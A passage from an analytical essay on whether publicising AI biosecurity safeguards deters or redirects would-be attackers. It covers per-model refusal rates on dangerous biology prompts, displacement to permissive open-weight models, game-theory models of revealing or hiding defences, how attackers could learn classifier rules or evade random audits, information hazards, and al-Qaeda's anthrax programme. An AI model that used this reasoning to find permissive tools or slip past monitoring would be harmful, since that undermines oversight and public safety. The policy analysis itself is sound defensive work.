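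Other tests support this conclusion. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot study of terrorist misuse in which AI models' guardrails performed poorly and modified open-weight models had almost none. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model scored just 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best open and closed models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

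An attacker may not need to modify anything. SecureBio's *BioTIER* measures how often models refuse dangerous biology questions when a user simply asks. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with any ordinary user, and 149 concern research that only verified scientists should get help with. The other 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them. SecureBio's researchers put each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, then retested four of the leading closed models in July 2026.

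| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Re-run, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest of the 52) | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Best open-weight model | 47.1% | |
| Lowest of the 52 | 5.6% | |

The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, or 95.2%. Using six models together raised the total only to 388, so an attacker would gain little by combining them. Even the four leading closed models in the July re-run together answered around 60% of the prompts, although Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that figure. The most cautious model in the table therefore does very little to limit what a determined person can get from the others.

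The results are limited as evidence about substitutes. The researchers counted whether a model gave a substantive answer but did not check whether the answer was correct or useful, so they treat the figures as an upper bound on access to information. Many of the most permissive models were old or small, so an attacker who chose one because it rarely refused might get worse answers. The researchers also tested only direct questions in English, without jailbreaks, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model would resist a skilled attacker.

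For a defender, the worst substitute is a model that is both capable and permissive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested one such candidate. This open-weight model was a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones. The same model refused about a third of SecureBio's own set of dangerous prompts, so its behaviour depends on what a user asks for.

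SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at around four months, and concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The four-month figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison of general capability, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. If the figure is roughly right, the fourth premise holds best in the first few months after a major closed release, when no open-weight model can do the same work.

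Substitutes are less convenient for some attackers than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. A novice who gives up after two refusals on a familiar chatbot may never look for another model. An organised group needs only one member who can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no developer can monitor its use. A state can do that easily, or train its own model.

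Attackers also have little information for comparing models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. SecureBio's public tracker of refusal rates gives regulators and customers some of this information, but an attacker could use it to find a permissive model. To reduce this risk, SecureBio's researchers share the prompts only on request, and they did not name the topic that most of the 52 models answered every time.

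### When publicity moves attackers elsewhere

Displacement can make accurate publicity about strong safeguards backfire. In the following example all the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of success | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model, as attackers imagine it | 12% | 2% |
| Guarded model, in truth | 5% | 15% |
| Open-weight model | 8% | 1% |

Suppose 100 would-be attackers all choose the guarded model because they think it gives them the best chance. Five succeed and the developer detects 15. The developer then publishes convincing evidence of the true figures, and all 100 switch to the open-weight model. Now eight succeed and one is detected. The attackers understood and believed the message, but it led to three more successful attacks and 14 fewer detections.

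If 37.5 of the 100 would-be attackers give up and the other 62.5 succeed 8% of the time, five attacks succeed, the same number as before. Publicity therefore reduces the number of successful attacks only if more than 37.5% of would-be attackers give up. If some never hear the news and carry on as before, the same threshold applies to those who react to it, so more than three must give up for every five who switch.

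The break-even share is 1 minus the ratio of the two true success rates, here 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%. If the open-weight model offered only a 4% chance of success, publicity would help even if everyone switched to it. But if the developer improved its safeguards until the guarded model offered a 1% chance, 87.5% would have to give up for publicity to break even. Better safeguards therefore make displacement more harmful, because nearly all the people whom publicity drives away would have failed if they had stayed.

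Whether enough attackers give up depends on how much they value doing nothing. Suppose each attacker values success at 100 and counts arrest as a loss of 50. Before the publicity, using the guarded model looks worth 11 (12% of 100, minus 2% of 50), and using the open-weight model is worth 7.5. After the publicity, attackers know that using the guarded model is worth less than zero. An attacker then gives up only if doing nothing is worth between 7.5 and 11, because anyone who valued it more would not have planned an attack, and anyone who values it less will switch to the open-weight model. If the attackers' values for doing nothing are spread evenly between 0 and 11, about 32% give up. That is less than the 37.5% needed to prevent a rise in successful attacks, which increase slightly from 5 to about 5.5. The rise is larger if many attackers are desperate people for whom doing nothing is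 worth less than zero.

The example also allows each attacker only one attempt, which understates the value of detection. If detection ends an attacker's efforts and everyone else who fails tries once more, the break-even share rises to about 41%. If attackers keep trying until they succeed or get caught, a quarter of those using the guarded model eventually succeed, compared with 89% of those using the open-weight one, and the break-even share is about 72%. Real attackers have limited time and money, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between.

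The example may be too pessimistic. It assumes that attackers know about the open-weight model, judge it correctly and can run it. In practice some will not bother with it. Others may read that one company monitors its users and assume that every company does, in which case publicity about one model would protect several. The example also assumes that attackers start out overrating the guarded model. If they already prefer the open-weight one, news that the guarded model is even worse for them will not change their choice. The best measurements of how often people switch come from crime prevention and aviation security.

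### Attackers who would have failed anyway

Deterring someone who was bound to fail does not prevent an attack, although it may save investigators some work. This weakens the case for deterrence most when the would-be attackers are novices. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the weapons are so complex to build and use.

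It is less clear how far AI has changed this. *BioTIER* cites a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), which tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but so many people in both groups failed to complete the work that it could have missed a real effect, and there were signs of benefit on individual steps. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by contrast, reports that controlled trials have shown significant gains among people with modest scientific backgrounds. These results can be compatible if the trials measured different things, since a model may improve people's written plans more than their laboratory work. Models have also become much more capable since mid-2025, so a null result from that period is weak reassurance now. In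 August 2026 Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

The fifth premise is more plausible for an organised group with some trained members, because such a group might get far enough for a model's help to determine whether it succeeds. It is most plausible for a state, which has its own laboratories and specialists. But states and capable groups can also most easily do without the guarded model, because they have the best substitutes for it. The people who are easiest to deter would mostly have failed anyway.

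This leaves a fairly narrow set of people whom publicity about safeguards could usefully deter. One plausible example is someone with some scientific training who works alone, is cautious about arrest, depends on a well-known commercial model and doesn't want the trouble of running another. Such people may be rare, but a biological attack could kill so many that deterring even one of them might be quite valuable, provided that the same publicity doesn't lead others to switch to a better tool.

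### Which layers deter which attackers

RAND's researchers rely on model safeguards mainly to disrupt attackers and look elsewhere for most of their deterrence. In August 2026 RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, on the principle that no single safeguard is enough. The measures fall into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
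- One expands the screening of customers and products for the biological materials that a weapon would require.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of AI use and through the sharing of warning signs between companies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks, through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The last group deters in both of the ways Snyder described. A rapid response deters by denial, because an attacker achieves less if doctors contain the outbreak quickly. Attribution deters by punishment, and it also makes American officials' warnings to rival states more credible. Early warning supports both response and attribution.

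RAND's researchers match these layers to different attackers. They expect that cutting off materials and information may disrupt a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, but may be more likely to hold back if an attack becomes more expensive or the risk of getting caught rises. In the interview about open-weight models, Guerra said safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme, though early detection and attribution might.

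This division of labour also helps with the problem of substitutes. An attacker can avoid one company's classifiers by switching to another model, but switching does not affect whether a DNA supplier checks its customers, how fast a health agency spots an outbreak or whether investigators can trace it. Publicity about those layers therefore gives attackers no reason to switch models and, if it persuades them at all, makes the whole project look less promising.

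Attackers can still look for gaps elsewhere, for instance by ordering materials from a country with laxer screening. RAND's researchers found that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, and cautioned that some would take years to build and test. Advertising those measures before they exist would be a bluff, which a state with competent intelligence services might well discover.

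## When a defender gains by revealing or hiding its defences

Even if attackers would believe honest evidence about a defence, the defender may be better off keeping that evidence private. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, economists and engineers built formal models of this choice, mostly about terrorists choosing among physical targets. The models' recommendations conflict, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

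### The case for defending in the open

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, modelled a defender who can only guess how much an attacker values each target. In the simplest version, the defender first divides its resources between two targets, knowing how much it would lose from a successful attack on each. The attacker sees the division, and so knows the chance *p* that an attack on each target would succeed. It then attacks the target with the higher *a* × *p*, where *a* is the value it places on success there. Spending on defence has diminishing returns, and no amount makes a target perfectly safe.

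In this game the defender never does worse by showing its defences. Bier (2005) gave the reason in an earlier, less mathematical paper with the same title. If the attacker couldn't see the defences, the defender would choose how to divide them among the targets and the attacker would try to anticipate that choice. The defender could announce the same division and lose nothing, or announce a different one that steers the attacker towards a target where an attack does less harm.

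Because defences can steer attackers towards other targets, a target can be too well protected. In an example with invented figures, the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on a port and 40 from one on a stadium. Attacks succeed 50% of the time at the port and 10% at the stadium, and the defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker will choose the port. The expected loss is 40.8 (80% of 50, plus 20% of 4). If the defender relaxes security at the stadium until attacks there succeed 20% of the time, and this lowers the chance of an attack on the port to 70%, the expected loss falls to 37.4. The attacker is now more likely to choose the stadium, where an attack will probably fail, much as with the guarded model in the earlier example of displacement.

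The basic game assumes that the attacker always attacks some target. In a fuller version, attacking has an opportunity cost *K*, and the attacker attacks only if *a* × *p* exceeds *K* for at least one target. Visible defences can then deter attacks as well as redirect them.

The case for openness is weaker when targets have different owners, as AI models do. An owner who makes one target safer pushes some attackers towards the others, and has little reason to care. Bier calls this a "security race", in which the owners together spend more than a single defender would. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, found a similar incentive in computer security. Attackers who want money prefer easier victims, so owners of well-protected systems can deter them by advertising that protection. An AI developer could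 likewise gain from publishing strong results even if every attacker it deterred went to a competitor.

Bier also listed situations outside the model in which secrecy might be better. Some hackers enjoy breaking into the most secure systems. Others don't know which computer holds the valuable data, and could find out by seeing which one the owner guards most heavily. A defender that has spent its money badly would want to hide that.

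### Defences that reveal a weakness

In the Bier model, the attacker can see how vulnerable each target is. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows this better than the attacker does. The defender again moves first, but the attacker now tries to infer vulnerability from the defender's spending. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the damage if an attack comes, but they also suggest the site is weak and so make an attack more likely.

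Powell found that the second effect is usually stronger if an extra dollar buys no more safety at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one. The defender then "pools", dividing its resources the same way however vulnerable the sites are, so the attacker learns nothing from the division. If more vulnerable sites are easier to improve, strengthening them may be worthwhile even though the attacker will notice.

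An AI developer faces a similar choice when it finds that its model is unusually dangerous in one area of biology. If it visibly tightened its filters on that area, attackers would learn where the model is most dangerous. Anthropic's refusal in 2025 to say which weapons worried it most fits Powell's reasoning. However, its new classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, which revealed part of the answer.

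A defender can also reveal how much protection exists without revealing where it is. Bier's example is the air marshals who travel undercover on some American flights. Suppose there are three marshals for ten flights, and a hijacking succeeds 5% of the time on a guarded flight and 50% of the time on an unguarded one. Hijackers act only if their chance of success is above 40%. If the airline publishes the marshals' schedule, hijackers choose an unguarded flight and have a 50% chance. If it publishes only the number of marshals and assigns them at random, the chance on any flight is 36.5%, so they don't try. If it also hides the number, hijackers who guess there is only one marshal will estimate their chance at 45.5% and go ahead. A formal analysis by Dighe, Zhuang and Bier (2009) found that this kind of partial secrecy can make deterrence cheaper when defences come in indivisible units.

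### When silence is bad news

Staying silent can have consequences for a defender, because readers draw conclusions from silence. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers can check a seller's claims, nearly every seller will disclose the quality of its products, even when that quality is fairly poor. Economists call this "unravelling".

Suppose five developers have safeguards that fail against 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of attacks, and that anyone can verify a published figure. If none of them publishes, readers will assume that each fails at the average rate, 20.4%. The developers at 2%, 10% and 20% would all look better by publishing, so they do. Readers then assume that the remaining two fail at their average rate, 35%, which gives the 30% developer a reason to publish as well. Only the 40% developer stays silent, and readers can infer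 from its silence that it has the worst safeguards.

This result depends on conditions that may not hold for safeguards. Publishing must have no downside for the developer. In the example, the 30% developer gains only five points by separating itself from the worst one, so even a small downside, such as giving attackers useful hints, could keep it silent. Readers must also notice when a result is missing, but someone who reads one company's report may not realise that it leaves out a test other companies publish.

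Unravelling depends most on readers believing that the developer has no legitimate reason for silence. But details of a safeguard may help attackers or competitors, and the legal scholar Peter Swire treats these as separate motives for secrecy in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A redaction is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than unravelling suggests, though developers with something to hide can use the same reasons as an excuse.

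Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, studied whether a defender should tell the truth about its defences, lie or say nothing. They found that secrecy or deception can be best for the defender when the attacker is unsure what kind of defender it faces. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended that model to repeated attacks. In each period the defender invests in either short-term measures, such as police patrols, or lasting ones, then describes its choice truthfully, lies about it or says nothing. The attacker observes this response, decides whether to attack, and learns from the result.

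In one numerical example, the attacker initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. Each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 6 and a success adds 20, so attacking is worthwhile only against a weak defender. Staying silent lowers the defender's payoff by 1, while telling the truth doesn't change it. In the first period, the strong defender always stays silent and the weak one does so a third of the time. After silence, the attacker thinks there is a 75% chance that the defender is weak and expects to break even by attacking. It attacks 85% of the time after silence and every time after an open statement.

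Silence helps the strong defender here because it is a costly signal. It probably doesn't help AI developers in the same way. A company with excellent safeguards gives up praise and customers by staying silent, but a company with poor safeguards has little good news to withhold, so it loses less. Zhuang and colleagues also found that secrecy and deception were rarely the best choice in their model, though both are much more common in real life. They suspected that the difference was partly because game theory assumes unrealistically rational players.

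### An example with weak and strong safeguards

The figures in the next example are also invented. There are 100 systems, each with one would-be attacker, and for now attackers can't switch targets. Attacks succeed 30% of the time against weak safeguards and 2% of the time against strong ones. Attackers know these rates and what share of systems have weak safeguards, but not which ones. They attack only if their chance of success is above 15%.

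| Weak systems | Chance of success under general silence | Successes if all stay silent | Successes if all publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 13.2% | 0 | 12 |
| 60 of 100 | 18.8% | 18.8 | 18 |

If 40 of 100 systems are weak, silence deters every attacker because the strong systems lower the average chance of success. Full disclosure reveals which systems are weak, and 12 of the attacks on them succeed. If 60 are weak, silence deters no one. Disclosure is then slightly better because it deters the 40 people who would have attacked strong systems, although fewer than one of them would have succeeded on average. The best policy switches from silence to disclosure when about 46% of systems are weak, which gives an attack on an unknown system a 15% chance of success.

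Even when silence protects every developer, that protection ends if enough strong developers publish. Attackers already leave the strong developers alone, but customers and regulators may reward them for publishing. With 40 weak systems, up to 13 of the 60 strong developers can publish while the chance of a successful attack on a silent system stays at or below 15%. If a fourteenth publishes, attacking any silent system becomes worthwhile, even though every published result is true. If all 60 publish, only the weak systems remain silent, so attackers can identify them and the outcome is the same as under full disclosure.

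Disclosure looks much worse if attackers can switch targets. If all 100 attackers can move to a system they know is weak, 30 succeed, whether 40 or 60 systems were weak to begin with. However, the example leaves out any improvement in safeguards that disclosure causes. Public embarrassment may lead developers of weak systems to fix them, while general silence removes some of the pressure to do so. If the share of weak systems then rises from 40% to 50%, silence will no longer deter any of the attackers, though it deterred all of them at 40%.

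The result also depends on attackers correctly estimating the share of weak systems. If 40% of systems are weak but attackers believe that 60% are, silence doesn't deter them and about 13 attacks succeed. An industry body could correct the mistake by publishing the true share without naming any company, as the airline publishes the number of marshals but not their flights.

Attackers' attitudes to risk also matter. Qian, Haskell and Tambe's *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* points out that most models assume attackers care only about the average outcome, although studies have found that some attackers, such as terrorist groups, avoid risk. If cautious attackers wanted a 20% chance of success before acting, silence would deter them even with 60 weak systems. Reckless attackers who would accept 10% would go ahead even with 40. Some people don't respond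 to defences at all. The model in Shan and Zhuang's *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (2013) drops the usual assumption that the attacker is fully strategic.

### Defences that stop working once known

In the cases discussed so far, publishing changes what attackers believe about a defence but not how well it works. Military planners often face a harder problem because some capabilities, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, with great success. After a spy ring revealed this to the Soviet Union, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their lost tracking ability.

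A government can't deter an adversary with a capability it keeps secret. The adversary may not believe an announcement without proof, but proof may show it how to defeat the capability. Green and Long (2020) found in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to respond. In 1983, for example, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that the Soviets had lied about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

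Sometimes a government can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. AI developers can show that their safeguards work without lying by running a public bounty and publishing the results but not the methods.

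### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

Many computer security experts distrust any defence that depends on keeping its design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system, so long as the key stayed secret. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can study the widely used RSA method, and each user keeps only a private key secret. People trust RSA largely because years of public attacks on it have failed.

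Soldiers have traditionally taken the opposite view, and Swire tried to explain when each side is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

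Publishing the code of a widely used program is an open-source case, because outsiders find flaws and thousands of users learn to fix them. In the military case, such as revealing where the booby traps around a base are, disclosure helps attackers. A new weakness in AI safeguards often belongs under information sharing, because disclosing it would help both other developers and attackers. Under Swire's argument, wide disclosure makes sense when there are many defenders who can't be told without also telling attackers. There are only a few leading AI developers, so warning them privately is much more practical.

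How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, compares a pit covered with leaves to a high wall. The pit works well against the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it, while the wall works just as well when everyone can see it. Secrecy is therefore most useful when attackers can try only once, learn little from trying and don't talk to each other. These conditions don't hold in much of computer security, where attacks take few resources and hackers share what they find.

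Suppose a safeguard with a hidden gap stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through, but the chance rises to 64% after 20 tries and 92% after 50. If the company closes the account after three tries, the chance is only 14%, as long as the person can't open another. Limiting attempts therefore makes hiding the gap more useful, because it keeps an attacker's chance of success closer to that of a single try.

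Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, objected on a public mailing list that Swire had misunderstood how attackers work (Aitel, 2004). Researchers look for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, he wrote, where they can restart it as often as they like without the owner seeing. Swire had replied to an earlier version of this point that some software runs only on someone else's machine, to which an attacker may not have continuous access. Swire's point holds for AI models that a company runs online, because a tester has to send every attempt to the company, which may notice. Aitel's holds for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can test its safeguards indefinitely and in private, so keeping their design secret offers little protection.

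Dusko Pavlovic challenged Kerckhoffs's principle in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Security theory usually allows for limits on an attacker's computing power but assumes that the attacker will find any workable method. Real attackers also have limited skill and ingenuity, so hiding a system's defences from them can add some security, especially if the system learns from their probing and adapts. Attackers helped by a capable AI model are presumably less limited in this way than attackers were in 2011.

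### Which AI safeguards survive exposure

Identity checks are similar to Swire's high wall, because publishing that they exist gives away very little. An attacker who learns that a company verifies customers before giving them fuller access to biology capabilities still needs a convincing identity, and using a false one adds expense and risk.

Random audits also work when attackers know about them, if they are frequent enough. Suppose a company carefully reviews a random 10% of conversations, and planning an attack takes 30 conversations. An attacker who knows the rate, but not which conversations the company will pick, has about a 4% chance of avoiding review altogether. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 74%, and publishing the figure would reassure attackers. A company with a high rate can therefore advertise it, while one with a low rate has a security reason to keep it secret, which is Bier's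 point about badly spent money.

Monitoring resembles the hidden cameras that Swire treats as a special case. An intruder who falls into a pit shows others where it is, but a camera can record a hundred intruders without any of them finding it. A developer can therefore announce that it reviews conversations while hiding what the reviewers look for. Each time it closes an account, though, it gives the user a chance to work out what prompted the closure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised Swire's paper but noted that it ranks factors such as how much attackers learn from each attempt only as high or low. Without a finer measure, developers have to guess how long a hidden rule will stay hidden.

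Classifiers fall between defences that are better revealed and those that are better hidden. A developer can safely disclose that it uses them, but their exact rules and known gaps are better kept hidden, although users learn a little about them each time a request is blocked. Anthropic's 2025 challenge partly tested Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, because participants knew they were facing classifiers and could keep trying. So few completed the challenge that those classifiers probably didn't depend mainly on surprise.

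Only secrecy keeps attackers from exploiting an unrepaired weakness. By Green and Long's reasoning, a developer should conceal it while attackers could exploit it faster than the developer could repair it. After the repair, publishing the weakness helps attackers much less, unless a competitor's model still has it. Publication may also help other developers find the same weakness in their own models.

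## How publication can attract or instruct an attacker

Most formal models of disclosure start with someone who has already decided to attack and is choosing a target. A published report can also reach people before they have thought of using biology or an AI model, or after they have started work and need help. In these cases, the danger comes from what they learn about the weapon or the tool, even if they learn nothing about the defences.

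### Five kinds of information hazard

Most of the vocabulary for these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways spreading true information can cause harm but does not estimate how common or serious they are. Five of these ways apply to model reports.

| Hazard | What spreads | Where it could arise in a model report |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A general possibility, without details | A high capability score, or a trial in which novices did much better with the model |
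| Data | Details that someone can use directly | Test questions with their answers, or a working jailbreak |
| Template | An example to copy | A case study of real misuse, or a threat model that sets out an attack in stages |
| Attention | Notice of something already public | A threat model that names the most worrying weapon, or a ranking that names the most permissive model |
| Signalling | Evidence of the sender's hidden qualities | A statement that a filter covers only one subject, or a conspicuous redaction |

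Data hazards are the easiest to recognise, and developers already keep most of them out of public reports. Idea hazards are harder to remove because a report can convey them with very little detail. In Bostrom's example, the atomic bomb, a capable developer can work out much of the rest once it knows that such a weapon is possible. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns on similar grounds that demonstrating a weakness in practice may add to the hazard of describing it in theory. By that reasoning, publishing a trial in which an AI model helped novices is more hazardous than speculating that a model might help them.

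A report can create an attention hazard even if every fact in it is already known. An attacker has to work out which of the many ways to do harm are worth pursuing. Suppose there are 50 candidate methods, only two of which would work, and an attacker has time to look into five. Choosing at random gives a 19% chance of finding at least one that works. If experts publicly worry about ten methods that include both, an attacker who picks five of those ten has a 78% chance. But if the ten methods include neither, an attacker who picks from them will find neither.

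Bostrom's examples of signalling hazards concern reputation. Serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for instance, so nobody studies it properly. Similarly, an AI company that publishes alarming biology results may look more reckless than a competitor that ran no tests, which gives it a reason to test less or withhold its results.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that many attacks would require several pieces of knowledge, and that the most hazardous piece to publish is the one hardest to find. This may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Information is also more hazardous if it can make up for something else that attackers lack, such as money or skilled staff.

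Both points apply to capability evaluations. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is meant to measure know-how that is hard to find in print. Readers who see that a model scored highly learn which model might supply that know-how, though the score itself doesn't contain it.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

The best historical evidence that public warnings can attract attackers is a message written on 15 April 1999 by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda and later its leader. He addressed it to Muhammad Atef, who led al-Qaeda's military committee. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found records of al-Qaeda's weapons work on computers bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller said the computers came from Atef's office.

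Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He added that they could be as destructive as nuclear weapons and were very difficult to defend against. He thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to begin, and asked Atef to find someone who could obtain more publications.

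René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna (2009), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, reconstructed what followed, partly from interviews with intelligence officers involved in the arrests and questioning. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a programme in May 1999, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax and for vaccines. Rauf got neither and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

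Al-Qaeda then asked its allies in Jemaah Islamiya, a militant group in South-East Asia, for a replacement. They provided Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from California. Sufaat took part in church bombings in Indonesia in December 2000 before going to Afghanistan. The timing of his arrival may be why some later accounts date the whole programme to 2001. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. An attempt to restart the programme in Indonesia failed when a microbiologist there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

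### William Cohen's bag of sugar

Al-Zawahiri did not say which of the enemy's warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest William Cohen, the US Defense Secretary, as one possible source. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

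Pita and Gunaratna cite earlier work by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg for both the connection to Cohen and the photograph, so their article doesn't independently corroborate either. Al-Zawahiri also wrote of repeated concerns, which suggests that no single broadcast was responsible. But Cohen's performance was the sort of warning he described, and it was more memorable than most. Bostrom would class the bag of sugar as an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid presentation affects people in a way that a dry account of the same facts would not.

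Cohen's demonstration also left out nearly all the difficulty of making and spreading such a weapon, which had troubled even the American and Soviet state programmes. Al-Zawahiri seems to have concluded from the warnings that the work would be easy, but al-Qaeda's experience suggests otherwise. Part of what attracted al-Qaeda therefore falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. A model report with an accurate and impressive capability score could be worse, because anyone it attracted would find a tool that does help.

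### How much the message proves

Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, draws from the message the strong conclusion that overheated American discussion "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. In a 2006 opinion article for the Los Angeles Times, Leitenberg wrote that such hype was almost certainly the "single major factor" in terrorists' interest in biological weapons.

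It is fair to conclude from al-Zawahiri's message that public warnings drew his attention to these weapons and influenced what he believed about them. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit American officials falsely, and the programme began within weeks. It is much less clear that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons without the warnings.

Al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction well before 1999. Its formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for them. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced this interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Leitenberg himself dates al-Qaeda's anthrax effort from 1997, and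 if it began before November of that year, Cohen can't have prompted it.

Tenet and al-Zawahiri may both be right. The Tokyo attack could have interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons generally, and American warnings could then have directed it towards biological ones. The attack probably prompted some of those warnings. If both men are right, the warnings affected al-Qaeda's choice of weapon more than its wish to kill large numbers of people.

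The message is also a single document, and its author was arguing for a new project, so may well have exaggerated both the enemy's fear and how easy the work would be. The anthrax programme's small initial budget suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders were not very committed at first, since the uranium had cost at least 375 times as much.

How dangerous the attraction proved depends on how close the programme came to working, which experts dispute. Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna report that Rauf never found a dangerous strain, and Leitenberg reports that the group as a whole never did. A US presidential commission claimed in 2005 that al-Qaeda had obtained a pathogen, which the commission called "Agent X". Leitenberg takes this to mean anthrax and thinks the claim is mistaken. A facility in Kabul did hold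 a harmless strain for making animal vaccines, which may explain some of the confusion. Rauf's letters describe failure, so the more sceptical accounts seem better supported for the period up to 2000. There is less evidence about Sufaat's work in 2001.

Events after 2001 also weaken Leitenberg's case. In the autumn of that year, anthrax posted to several American addresses killed five people, and the FBI later blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. By Leitenberg's count, the government then authorised $57 billion for biodefence, and officials warned about bioterrorism constantly. Yet Leitenberg found no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun developing biological agents by 2009. If alarm attracted terrorists as powerfully as Leitenberg argued, at least a few more groups would probably have tried. Some may have tried in secret, and intensive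 counterterrorism probably discouraged or disrupted others, so this is only moderate evidence that the effect is small.

### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda's later reasoning

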